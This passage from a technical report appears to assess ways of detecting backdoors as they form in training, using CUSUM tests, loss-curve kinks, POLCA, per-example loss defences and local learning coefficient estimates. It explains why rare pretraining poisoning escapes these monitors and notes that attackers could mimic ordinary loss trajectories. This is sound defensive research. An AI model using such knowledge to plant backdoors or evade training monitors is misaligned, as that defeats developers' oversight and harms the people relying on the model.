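| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

With a threshold of 2, the test raises a false alarm at measurement 4. If the user then resets the total to zero, the test detects the real change at measurement 9. With a threshold of 4, there is no false alarm, and the test detects the change at measurement 10. With a threshold of 5, it detects the change at measurement 12. A rule that fires only when a single value is more than three standard deviations from the mean would miss the change.

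The result from one short series depends heavily on luck, so statisticians compare thresholds by their long-run averages. The average time between false alarms is the average number of measurements before the test fires when nothing has changed, and its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate per measurement. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) gives an approximation by David Siegmund for these averages. For *k* = 0.5 and a lasting rise of one standard deviation, the approximation gives the following figures.

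| Threshold | Average measurements between false alarms | Average measurements needed to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |
| 9.7 | about 105,000 | 19.7 |

A threshold of 5 is common in factories, but it would produce about one false alarm per clean run of 1,000 checkpoints. Raising it to 9.7 lowers the per-run rate to about 1%. This makes false alarms more than 100 times rarer and doubles the detection delay. Xie and colleagues give the general result that, at high thresholds, the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. The delay is also shorter when the change is larger relative to the noise.

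A delay of 20 measurements may still be too long. In one of the distillation backdoors that Fu and colleagues studied, the model learned the backdoor within about 150 steps. With a measurement every 50 steps, 20 measurements take 1,000 steps. A detector would need to measure such a run far more often, but closely spaced measurements are more likely to have correlated errors.

All these averages assume that measurements are independent and that their distribution stays the same until the change. Xie and colleagues list dependence and drift among the main difficulties in modern applications, and training has both. For example, loss falls throughout a normal run, so a test that treats the starting loss as normal will eventually raise a false alarm. Researchers can subtract the trend they expect in a clean run, and can set thresholds from clean reruns of the same recipe instead of relying on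 the formula.

### What a validation study should fix and report

Researchers can make a detector look better than it is by adjusting it after they have seen the test results. This has been a problem in research on detecting epileptic seizures, where a detector also has to find rare events in long recordings. Of the 21 studies reviewed in *Ictal autonomic changes as a tool for seizure detection*, ten trained and tested their algorithm on the same data.

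Jeppesen, Christensen and colleagues (2025) set a better example in *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*. They fixed the algorithm in advance, used the first ten patients to adjust the system, and left those patients out of the results. They used each remaining patient's first 24 hours to set a personal threshold. Experts who could not see the detector's output then marked the seizures from video and brain recordings. An alarm counted as a hit if it came during a seizure or within a minute of one, and several alarms within five minutes counted as one.

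The detector caught 90.5% of 42 seizures, with a 95% confidence interval from 77.4% to 97.3%. It averaged 2.5 false alarms a day, but the median patient had only 1.1, so a few patients accounted for a large share. The hit rate comes from only 17 of the 36 patients who had seizures. The others did not qualify, because the method works only when a seizure sharply raises the heart rate. Anyone testing a detector on planted events likewise needs to disclose any events they leave out.

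Before testing a developmental detector, researchers should fix the signal, the threshold, the spacing of checkpoints and the rule for merging nearby alarms. They should also choose the main onset, the hit window, and the attack success rate at which an insertion counts as successful. They should divide whole runs between tuning and testing, because checkpoints from one run are too similar to appear in both. Finally, they need to decide what result would count as success. For a wrist-worn detector, *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System* set targets of fewer than two false alarms a day and a hit rate whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 70%.

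The study should then report:

- the number of planted, sham and clean runs, how many insertions took effect, and which runs it excluded and why;
- the hit rate at the fixed threshold, with a confidence interval, beside the rate at which the same windows contain alarms in matched clean runs;
- the false-alarm rate per run and per checkpoint, with an upper bound based on the number of independent runs;
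- where the false alarms fell, including whether they clustered in a few runs or at one stage of training;
- the delay from both data onset and behavioural onset, with the number of missed events beside it, since an average over hits alone leaves out the worst cases;
- the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, if there are enough clean runs to estimate its low end;
- separate results for each model size, training recipe, type of planted event and dose;
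- the share of flagged runs that would really be tampered with at several base rates, such as one in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000.

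## Kinks in the loss curve

The loss curve is the easiest signal to monitor because training programs already record it. A detector that uses it needs a rule for deciding when the slope has changed suddenly, and it works only if the planted event changes the curve noticeably.

### How to find a kink

A kink is a peak in the curve's acceleration, which is the rate at which its slope changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, locate it by comparing the change in loss just after a step with the change just before it:

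*A*(*t*) = [*L*(*t* + Δ) − *L*(*t*)] − [*L*(*t*) − *L*(*t* − Δ)]

Here *L*(*t*) is the loss at step *t*, and Δ is a fixed number of steps. The formula places the kink at the step where *A*(*t*) is largest.

A detector meant to catch the start of a sudden drop in loss should look for the most negative value of *A*. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) used the same formula on measures that rise as a model learns, such as accuracy on a grammar test, where the largest value marks the start of a rapid improvement. Loss falls as a model learns, so the largest value marks the point where a steep fall levels off. For example, if the loss at four evenly spaced checkpoints is 2.50, 2.48, 2.40 and 2.38, *A* is −0.06 at the second checkpoint, where the fall speeds up, and +0.06 at the third, where it slows down.

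The formula also returns a step for every curve, however smooth, because some value is always the largest. A detector therefore needs a threshold that allows for noise. If each loss measurement has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in *A* has standard deviation √6 σ, or about 2.4σ. A longer Δ helps because the effect of a lasting change in slope grows with Δ, while the noise stays the same. But a Δ much longer than the transition blurs it, and nobody knows in advance how long a backdoor will take to form.

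A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss that usually reverses. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, measures spikes against a rolling median of the loss over roughly the last 1% of training. Spikes can cause false alarms in a kink detector. If one measurement is 0.5 nats too high, *A* is −1.0 at that checkpoint, which looks like the start of a very large drop. The detector therefore has to remove spikes before testing for kinks.

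A real kink may still be benign, like the one that appears when induction heads form. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with several random seeds. In every run, the loss fell steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps as the model learned grammar.

### How far a backdoor moves the average loss

The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues scattered through pretraining are far too few to produce a visible kink in the average loss. Their reported average length is 1,680 tokens, so together they contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion on which the largest model trained. If learning the backdoor lowered the loss on every token in these documents by five nats, the average loss would fall by 5 × 0.0000016, or about 0.000008 nats. The five-nat figure is illustrative and probably generous, since part of each document is ordinary text.

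Ordinary variation between runs is much larger than the backdoor's effect. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained a model with 124 million weights, changing only the random seed for the starting weights or the data order. Even after smoothing, which removed much of the fluctuation from one step to the next, the loss curves differed by well over 0.0026 nats on average, more than 300 times the effect of the backdoor.

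A rough calculation gives the minimum step-to-step noise in a large run's loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, lists pretraining batches of 8.4 million to 33.6 million tokens. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of three nats and the tokens are independent, the batch average has a standard deviation of about 0.001 nats for the smallest batch and 0.0005 for the largest. Real noise is greater because tokens from the same document are related. Even without this extra noise, a cumulative-sum test would need tens of thousands of the largest batches to detect a lasting change of 0.000008 nats, and the 260-billion-token run would contain fewer than 8,000.

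A single poisoned document has a larger effect on the batch that contains it. Its 1,680 tokens are 0.02% of the smaller batch and 0.005% of the larger. If the loss on them differs from that of ordinary text by five nats, the batch average moves by 0.001 or 0.00025 nats. That is at most one standard deviation of the idealised noise, and about one clean batch in six moves that far in the same direction by chance. The effect also lasts only one step, so it appears as a blip rather than a change in slope.

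Measuring loss on held-out text does not help, because ordinary text does not contain the trigger. Subtracting the loss curve of a clean run removes some of the shared variation, but the two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), reordering the batches after a checkpoint led to differences of nearly 0.5 nats in a small model's held-out loss. A clean run matched on batch order avoids this problem, but replacing a few documents still slightly changes the weights from that point on.

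The average loss can reveal much larger changes to the data. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes runs with noise added to the training text, and counts a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. Some noisy runs diverged, and more did when the share of noise was higher. None of the 20 clean runs at each model size diverged, which puts the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate at about 14% per run. Of four runs that differed only in seed, two diverged. The rule detects damage to training, which an attacker who wants a working model with a hidden backdoor would try to avoid.

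A kink detector might also detect the fully poisoned batches that Souly and colleagues used in their most abrupt insertion. If the loss on every token in a batch changed by five nats, the batch's average loss would also change by five nats, about 600,000 times the effect of the scattered documents.

### Why many sudden changes can look smooth

The average loss also hides most of what a model learns in a clean run. Suppose each skill lowers the average loss by 0.01 nats over 1,000 steps, along a sigmoid curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again. If the model starts to learn a new skill every 100 steps, about ten are under way at any time, and the average loss falls steadily by about 0.01 nats every 100 steps. Each skill's curve has kinks, but they occur at different times and almost cancel out in the sum.

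Kangaslahti and colleagues tried to recover these hidden changes with a method called Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), which splits the loss in two ways. It looks at the loss on each token separately, because different tokens depend on different skills. It also splits the change in each token's loss according to the direction in which the weights moved, because predicting one token may require several skills.

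POLCA first chooses a set of directions in the space of weights, each a fixed combination of changes to many weights. At regular checkpoints, it adds the direction in which the loss on a sample of training data curves most sharply, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones. It later discards directions along which the average loss rose over training, since these probably reflect the weights bouncing back and forth rather than learning.

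POLCA then calculates how much of the change in each token's loss came from movement along each direction. This is approximately the slope of the loss in that direction multiplied by the distance the weights moved along it. If the slope is −0.2 nats per unit and the weights move 0.05 units, the movement lowered the token's loss by about 0.01 nats. POLCA also adds a small correction for curvature. Summing these contributions from checkpoint to checkpoint gives every token a separate loss curve for each direction.

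Finally, a clustering program groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes and leaves out any that fit no group. The kink formula gives each curve a time, and Kangaslahti and colleagues say a cluster has a hidden breakthrough if the average time for its curves falls after the ordinary loss curve has flattened.

### What POLCA found in arithmetic and English

The first test used a small transformer with about 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Kangaslahti and colleagues knew which skills each output digit required. Clustering tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position, because the model learned the positions at different times, but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1 from the previous column. In the best cluster, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry.

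With POLCA, the best cluster was 97% carries and contained 74% of the carry tokens that the program had not set aside as outliers. The method found hidden breakthroughs in 35.5% of clusters, compared with none when the researchers clustered on ordinary loss. Random directions still gave a cluster that was 90% carries, but only 3% of clusters had hidden breakthroughs.

The second test used a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded four of 30 directions and found that 22 of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some clusters changed suddenly along one direction while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

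The English result is harder to judge because nobody knows the full list of skills the model learned. The researchers labelled clusters by the parts of speech they contained and refined the labels by hand, but they had no known answer to check the labels against, as they had with carrying. Still, both tests make it plausible that many sudden changes occur while the loss curve looks smooth, at least in small models.

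### What POLCA would need to isolate a backdoor

POLCA can find a backdoor only if the text it measures includes the trigger. The English test measured 12,600 tokens. A random sample of that size from the poisoned 260-billion-token dataset would contain 0.02 poisoned tokens on average, so it would nearly always contain none. The clustering program required at least 300 tokens to form a cluster, and a sample would need about 190 million tokens to contain that many poisoned ones.

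A larger sample would not be enough with the same settings. The program measured how tightly curves were packed over a neighbourhood of one fifteenth of all the tokens, so a group that made up 0.00016% of them would hardly stand out at any sample size. The directions are also a problem, because POLCA chooses them from the curvature of the average loss on about 1,000 training examples, and a rare backdoor would barely affect that average.

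The method also becomes harder to run as models grow. It needs closely spaced checkpoints, the slope of the loss for every token it measures, and repeated curvature calculations. Kangaslahti and colleagues name the curvature calculations and the frequency of checkpoints as the main obstacles to using it on larger models.

Experimenters who planted the backdoor can avoid the sampling problem, because they know the trigger. They could measure the loss on a few thousand triggered passages at every checkpoint and compare it with the loss on the same passages in a clean run. This would show whether learning the backdoor produces a kink. If it doesn't, there is little point in looking for one with more complicated methods. A real defender could not use this test as a detector, because they would not know the trigger.

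Even a version of POLCA that could find backdoors would have a serious problem with false alarms. The arithmetic model was clean, so all its hidden breakthroughs were benign. Splitting the loss into more curves also gives a detector more chances to fire. If it follows three clusters along each of 26 directions, and each of the 78 curves has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm during a run, then 54% of clean runs would have at least one false alarm. A more sensitive method therefore needs a way to tell a backdoor from the many ordinary skills it reveals, and POLCA does not provide one.

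### Loss on individual training examples

The best evidence that loss can reveal planted data comes from image classifiers. Training usually goes through the same images many times, in passes called epochs, so researchers can follow the loss on each image from one epoch to the next. In a typical attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to some training images and gives them a false label.

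In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with each of nine attacks in turn. In all nine cases, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. Li and colleagues think this is because the model only has to connect the trigger to one label, which is much easier than learning to recognise objects.

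Li and colleagues found that simply removing the images with the lowest loss did not work well. The average loss on poisoned images can fall quickly while some of them still have high loss, and several attacks succeeded with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Later in training, many clean images have low loss too. To keep the two groups apart, they changed the training procedure so that whenever the loss on an image fell below 0.5, training pushed it back up. The loss on clean images stayed near 0.5, but the loss on many poisoned images fell too quickly for this to stop it. After 20 epochs, the method selected the 1% of images with the lowest loss and trained the model to unlearn them.

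Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 98% to 8%. On a clean dataset, it lowered accuracy only from 89.1% to 88.4%. However, the method always selects 1% of the images, whether or not any are poisoned, so it can make a model safer without showing that an attack took place.

Poisoned images do not always have the lower loss. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three attacks at several doses and found the same fast learning of poisoned images in most cases. But for the attack that uses a small patch, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, even though the backdoor eventually worked. Wu and colleagues suspect that the random image alterations commonly used in training disrupted the patch.

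They also found that the method of Li and colleagues depended heavily on how much of the data was poisoned. In one attack, all 500 images that the method selected were poisoned when 10% of the dataset was poisoned, but none were when the share was 5%. Even 5% is about 30,000 times the share of poisoned tokens in the training data of the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained.

### Scoring the whole loss history

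*Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) introduces BaDLoss, a method that treats an example's losses over successive epochs as a single trajectory. It does not assume that poisoned examples are learned faster. The defender needs 250 examples known to be clean. BaDLoss scores every other example by how far its trajectory is from the 50 most similar clean ones. The defender removes the 40% of examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

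This can catch examples that the model learns unusually quickly or slowly, or in an unusual pattern. In one attack, the loss on poisoned images was higher than on clean images until epoch 10 and lower afterwards.

Alex and colleagues tested BaDLoss against up to seven attacks in the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate from 81% to 8%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 88%. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images, only 0.28% of the training data was poisoned. The attack success rate fell from 89% to 16%, and accuracy from 58% to 54%.

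The defence worked partly because it removed so much data. About 8% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, so a perfect ranking would have eliminated every attack by removing the top 10%. The actual results were:

| Share of images removed | Average attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 92% |
| 10% | 82% | 91% |
| 20% | 60% | 91% |
| 30% | 33% | 90% |
| 40% | 11% | 88% |
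| 50% | 6% | 86% |

These figures come from a separate comparison of thresholds, in which removing 40% gave a slightly worse result than the 8% above.

On a dataset of traffic signs, BaDLoss removed 95% of the poisoned images, but also about a third of the clean ones. It removed 26% of the clean images in the most common classes and 53% in the rarest, probably because a model learns rare images more erratically. On ImageNet, at most 0.7% of the removed images could have been poisoned. Such errors are tolerable when removing clean images only lowers accuracy a little, but they would be unacceptable if someone had to investigate each flagged image.

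An attacker who knows about BaDLoss could also try to make poisoned examples follow ordinary loss trajectories. Alex and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it. They expect such an attack to require a lot of computation, because the attacker would have to train models repeatedly to tune the trigger.

### The gap in evidence on language models

Loss trajectories are harder to obtain for language models, which see most documents only once during pretraining. To follow one document, the developer has to recompute its loss at several checkpoints. Alex and colleagues estimate that computing the loss without updating the weights takes about a third as much compute as training on the same data. Scoring a full pretraining dataset at three checkpoints would therefore take about as much compute as the original run. Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for this to be practical.

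The closest recent test on language models measured gradients instead of loss. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change each weight. *GradSentry* (2026) computes the gradient separately for every fine-tuning example and measures how evenly it spreads over different directions. The spread was greater for poisoned examples than for clean ones across several datasets, attacks and doses, and removing the suspicious examples preserved performance on the intended task. This supports checking examples one by one, but it does not show that the loss on poisoned examples follows an unusual path. *UniGuardian* (2025) analyses how triggers affect a language model's loss, but it does so to detect attacks in prompts, not to find the step at which a model learned a backdoor.

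Some poisoned documents may be detectable without any training history. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) suggests that filters could catch gibberish because a language model assigns it such low probability. The same paper argues that documents designed to change a model's beliefs would probably pass most filters, since they can read like normal text. A detector that succeeds on the gibberish backdoor might therefore be responding only to the gibberish.

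A defender who tests suspicious examples separately could also wrongly conclude that they are harmless. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to install a backdoor by itself but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples helped the model learn that the trigger was what mattered. Loss recorded during the real run at least reflects the full mixture, which is one reason to prefer it to a trial run on a small sample.

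### Which version to use, and what it requires

The evidence favours loss on individual examples over the average loss, but only for finding suspicious data. The studies of image classifiers ranked examples within deliberately poisoned datasets. They did not set an alarm threshold and measure how often clean runs crossed it, so they give no false-alarm rate for deciding whether a run was tampered with. Nobody appears to have published such a test of loss trajectories on language models either.

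The two versions also require different access. Anyone with the training log can look for kinks in the average loss, without the weights or the data. Following individual examples requires the training data and either a record of each example's loss or enough checkpoints to recompute it, and BaDLoss also needs examples verified as clean. A developer has most of this during fine-tuning. An outside auditor who receives only the checkpoints would have to rely on measurements of the weights or activations.

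## Estimates of the local learning coefficient

An auditor with a checkpoint and a sample of text can estimate the checkpoint's local learning coefficient (LLC) without seeing the training log. The LLC measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. It is low when the weights can move in many directions without affecting the loss, and researchers call such a solution degenerate. They hope that the LLC changes noticeably when a model starts to compute its answers in a new way, even if the average loss hardly moves.

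### Two losses worked by hand

The definition starts from a local minimum of the loss, a point from which no small change to the weights lowers it. Suppose the loss may rise by up to ε, and let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings that stay within this allowance. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks too:

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(*m* − 1)

The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant *c* does not affect it, and the whole number *m* only contributes a slowly changing logarithmic factor.

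For a model with two weights and the loss *w*₁² + *w*₂², the settings with a loss of at most ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area is proportional to the first power of ε, so the LLC is 1. If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the area becomes 100 times smaller.

The loss *w*₁²*w*₂² is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minima form a cross instead of a single point. In the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss is at most ε wherever the product of the weights is between −√ε and √ε. Integrating gives this region an area of 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε). The power of ε is ½, so the LLC is ½, and *m* is 2 because of the logarithm. The same cut in ε makes this area only about six times smaller.

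In simple cases like the first, each independent direction adds ½ to the LLC if the loss rises as a square along it, ¼ if the loss rises as a fourth power, and nothing if the direction does not affect the loss. The steepness of the rise does not change the LLC. The loss 100*w*₁² + *w*₂² also has an LLC of 1, because the disc becomes a narrower ellipse whose area shrinks at the same rate. Measures of curvature would change a great deal.

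### Estimating the LLC by random sampling

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used an estimator designed by Edmund Lau and colleagues, which replaces the volume with an average loss:

λ̂ = *nβ* × [average of ℓ(*w*) − ℓ(*w*₀)]

Here *w*₀ is the checkpoint, and ℓ is the average loss on *n* samples of data. The formula averages ℓ(*w*) over random weight settings *w* near the checkpoint, drawn with probability proportional to exp(−*nβ*ℓ(*w*)), so high-loss settings are rare. Lau and colleagues set *β*, the inverse temperature, to 1/log *n*.

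A model with one weight *w* and loss *w*² shows why this estimate works. The random values of *w* follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2*nβ*), so their average loss is also 1/(2*nβ*). Multiplying by *nβ* gives ½, the correct LLC. With the loss *w*⁴, the average is 1/(4*nβ*) and the estimate is ¼.

To draw the random settings, researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. It starts at the checkpoint and repeatedly changes the weights by

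Δ*w* = (*s*/2) × [−*nβ*∇ℓ(*w*) + *γ*(*w*₀ − *w*)] + random noise of variance *s*

The first term lowers the loss on a small batch of data. The second pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint, with a strength *γ* that the researcher chooses. The noise moves the weights randomly, and the step size *s* controls how far they move at each step. The researcher runs several chains of these steps and averages the loss along them.

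For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps, with 100 text sequences per batch, a step size of 0.001 and a pull of 100. They set *nβ* to 21.7, which is 100/log 100, using the batch size instead of the dataset size. With a million samples, the original rule would give about 72,000. They explain that with values this high, the sampler has to take tiny steps, the gradient drowns out the noise, and the chains need to be much longer.

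The estimator is reasonably accurate in some cases where the theoretical value is known. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested networks that multiply a list of 100 numbers by two matrices of limited rank *r*. The theoretical LLC is 100*r* − 0.5*r*². A curve fitted to the estimates had the terms 87.3*r* − 0.43*r*², so the estimates had the right shape but were somewhat low.

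Checkpoints in the middle of training are usually not local minima, so the definition of the local learning coefficient does not strictly apply to them. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout training when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough. They say that explaining why this works is an open problem.

### How the sampler can imitate a transition

The pull that makes estimates stable also makes them depend on steepness, which the true LLC ignores. If the loss in some direction rises as *aw*², the estimator counts that direction as

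½ × 2*nβa* / (2*nβa* + *γ*)

instead of ½. With the settings for the language model, a direction where *a* is 2.3 counts as ¼, and one where *a* is 0.1 counts as only 0.02. A change in training that merely made the loss steeper in existing directions would therefore raise the estimate, even though the LLC stayed the same.

This may explain an odd result in Lakkapragada's paper. A polynomial of degree *d* should have an LLC of about *d*/2, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs came from a narrow range. The estimates may be low because high powers of small inputs are almost zero, so changing their coefficients barely affects the sampler. This seems more likely than Lakkapragada's suggestion that different coefficients can produce the same function on a narrow range, since two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients.

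The step size can create a larger false signal. With the same settings, once the loss in any direction rises faster than about 90*w*², each step overshoots by more than the last and the estimate diverges. If the steepest direction crosses that limit during training, the LLC curve jumps at that checkpoint whether or not the model has learned anything new. Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings that work at the end of training can make estimates diverge earlier in training.

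If the steps are too small, the chains explore too little and end before the estimate settles. If the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak, a chain can escape to weights with lower loss, which makes the estimate negative. Hoogland and colleagues recommend plotting the running estimate along each chain to catch these failures. Anyone using the LLC as a detector should also repeat the estimates around an alarm with a smaller step size, since a real transition should still appear.

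The estimates are somewhat noisy even with good settings. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the estimate with different random numbers on a second model, the standard deviation averaged 4.2 over training. They reduced the noise in the curves by using the same sequence of random numbers at every checkpoint.

### Stages in two small transformers

The main evidence that the LLC follows real changes comes from these two models. The first was a language model with about three million weights and two layers of attention heads. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed its LLC curve and placed a boundary wherever the curve was nearly flat, dividing training into five stages. They looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internals in each stage.

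| Training steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC estimate | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which tokens tend to follow each token |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Attention to the previous token, the first part of the induction mechanism |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
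| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different seeds. In three of the runs, the last stage split into smaller ones.

The second model had about 50,000 weights and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It also went through five stages, which were very similar across five seeds. The LLC estimate rose by 149 while the model learned to infer the rule. Over the next two stages the estimate fell by 56, although the average loss fell by only 0.12. During those stages, the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs, and many weights in its last normalization layer, which rescales activations, went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues think these zeroed weights explain part of the fall in the LLC estimate, because the output no longer depended on many of the other weights.

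This fall is the most interesting part of the study for backdoor detection because the LLC changed a lot while the average loss changed very little, and the model's behaviour got worse only on inputs that were rare in training. Standard curvature measures were less informative and revealed only one of the model's four stage boundaries. But the change was a side effect of ordinary training and affected a large share of the weights in one layer, and a backdoor need not cause a similar change.

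The study also does not show that the LLC can be used to raise an alarm at the right time. The smoothing used the whole curve, including checkpoints after each boundary, which a detector running during training would not have. The boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, and how flat the curve has to be to mark a boundary. Hoogland and colleagues also placed the boundaries first and then looked for behavioural and internal changes, so this is more of the retrospective evidence that Barez and colleagues criticized.

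Nobody had planted a backdoor or objective change in either model, so a detector that fired at every stage boundary would have raised at least four false alarms in each of the five language-model runs. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages. If they are right, a detector might not fire constantly, but it would be more likely to flag major benign transitions than a narrow backdoor.

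### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after a model has learned its training data almost perfectly. It is a useful test because the training loss gives hardly any warning of it.

In one experiment from *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 53, where sums wrap around to zero at 53. They repeated the run with 100 seeds and estimated the LLC from the training data alone. On average, the estimate rose, then fell as accuracy on new data improved sharply, while training accuracy stayed almost constant. They interpret the fall as a move from memorizing the answers to a simpler general method.

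The LLC did not have a clear advantage over curvature here, since someone could have detected grokking with either. An estimate of the total curvature of the loss also peaked before the improvement and then fell, closely following the LLC until grokking was over. After that, the LLC continued to fall while the curvature began to rise.

Testing a detector for false alarms also requires LLC estimates from runs where grokking never happens. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on the same addition problem, and 168 of them grokked. Lakkapragada measured the LLC only in those 168, once before grokking and once after, so the results don't show whether it changed just as much in the other 332.

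Lakkapragada tested whether changes in loss and the LLC predict how long a transition takes. In the networks that grokked, the relationship was weak but in the expected direction. In 60 runs of another toy model, it was in the opposite direction, but a cruder way of picking out the transitions from the loss curve returned it to the expected one. Planted events avoid part of this problem because they have recorded dates.

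The LLC fell during grokking but rose in most stages of the language model's training. Both are consistent with singular learning theory, which describes a trade-off between the loss and the LLC. Training can raise the LLC while lowering the loss or, if the loss is already close to zero, lower the LLC while leaving the loss about the same. A detector meant to catch any transition therefore has to respond to both rises and falls, which gives it more opportunities for false alarms.

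### Policies that earn the same reward

A signal that reveals a backdoor would have to distinguish models that perform equally well on every available test. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its actions, to teach a simulated mouse to reach cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

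The mouse typically went through three phases. At first it moved up or left at random. Next it always headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese, wherever the cheese was. Elliott and colleagues measured regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the mouse earned. Regret fell sharply at each transition, and the LLC estimate, calculated with regret in place of the loss, jumped at the same points. Over 23 runs, the estimate averaged 31, 107 and 562 in the three phases.

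Elliott and colleagues then repeated the estimates using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. In those episodes, a mouse that always heads for the corner earns the same reward as one that heads for the cheese, so measuring reward could not distinguish the second phase from the third. The LLC estimate still differed between the phases, averaging 103 in the second and 246 in the third.

However, the separation was unreliable. The standard deviation was 34 in the second phase and 149 in the third. If both sets of estimates were normally distributed, a random mouse from the third phase would have a higher estimate than one from the second about 83% of the time. With the cheese in its usual range of positions, this would happen almost 100% of the time. In a later version of the paper, Elliott and colleagues write that the transition was "frequently visible" in the corner episodes as a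 spike or a sudden change of slope, but that the estimates varied much more within and between runs. They think better sampler settings might help.

This is encouraging for backdoor detection because the LLC responded, at least on average, to something the mouse had learned about situations absent from the test. But those situations made up about two thirds of the mouse's training. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens, a share more than 400,000 times smaller.

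The same experiment also gives a reason to expect false alarms. During the second and third phases, the LLC estimate gradually fell although the mouse's behaviour stayed the same. Elliott and colleagues attribute the fall to the model representing the same policy in simpler ways as training continued. A detector that ignored slow changes would avoid these alarms but miss backdoors that form slowly.

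### Drift without a transition

The mouse's LLC drifted between transitions. An informal stress test posted on an online forum in 2026 was used to check for drift in runs with no transition. It used a toy network that has to compress several features into two numbers. Theory suggested that the network would stay on a plateau and then suddenly make full use of both numbers. About a quarter of the 20 runs, which differed only in their seed, followed this pattern. In the runs with a clear jump, the LLC estimate was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run.

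The post's next experiment changed how often each feature appeared in the data, so that the network kept only two features and no jump took place. The LLC drifted about three times as far in this setting as in the standard one. A detector that fired whenever the LLC moved by a set amount would therefore have raised more alarms in the setting with no jump to detect.

A forum post is weak evidence on its own, and this one omits the sampler settings, so the estimator could have caused the extra drift. Estimates from two different kinds of data may also be hard to compare directly. Still, researchers rarely run this kind of control, and the result is a good reason to measure drift in matched clean runs before choosing a threshold.

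### What a rare backdoor would do to the estimate

Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect a backdoor to raise the LLC. An idealised Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of *n*ℓ + λ log *n*, where *n* is the number of training samples (here, tokens). If a backdoor increases the LLC by Δλ and lowers the loss by *g* nats on each of *k* poisoned tokens, the learner acquires the backdoor once *kg* exceeds Δλ log *n*.

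The share of poisoned tokens does not appear in this condition, and the number of poisoned tokens needed grows only with the logarithm of the amount of training data. Log *n* rises by only 13% between the 12 billion tokens used for the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained and the 260 billion used for the largest. This fits their finding that a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents was enough. The agreement is only suggestive, because real training is not Bayesian and Δλ may be different in larger models.

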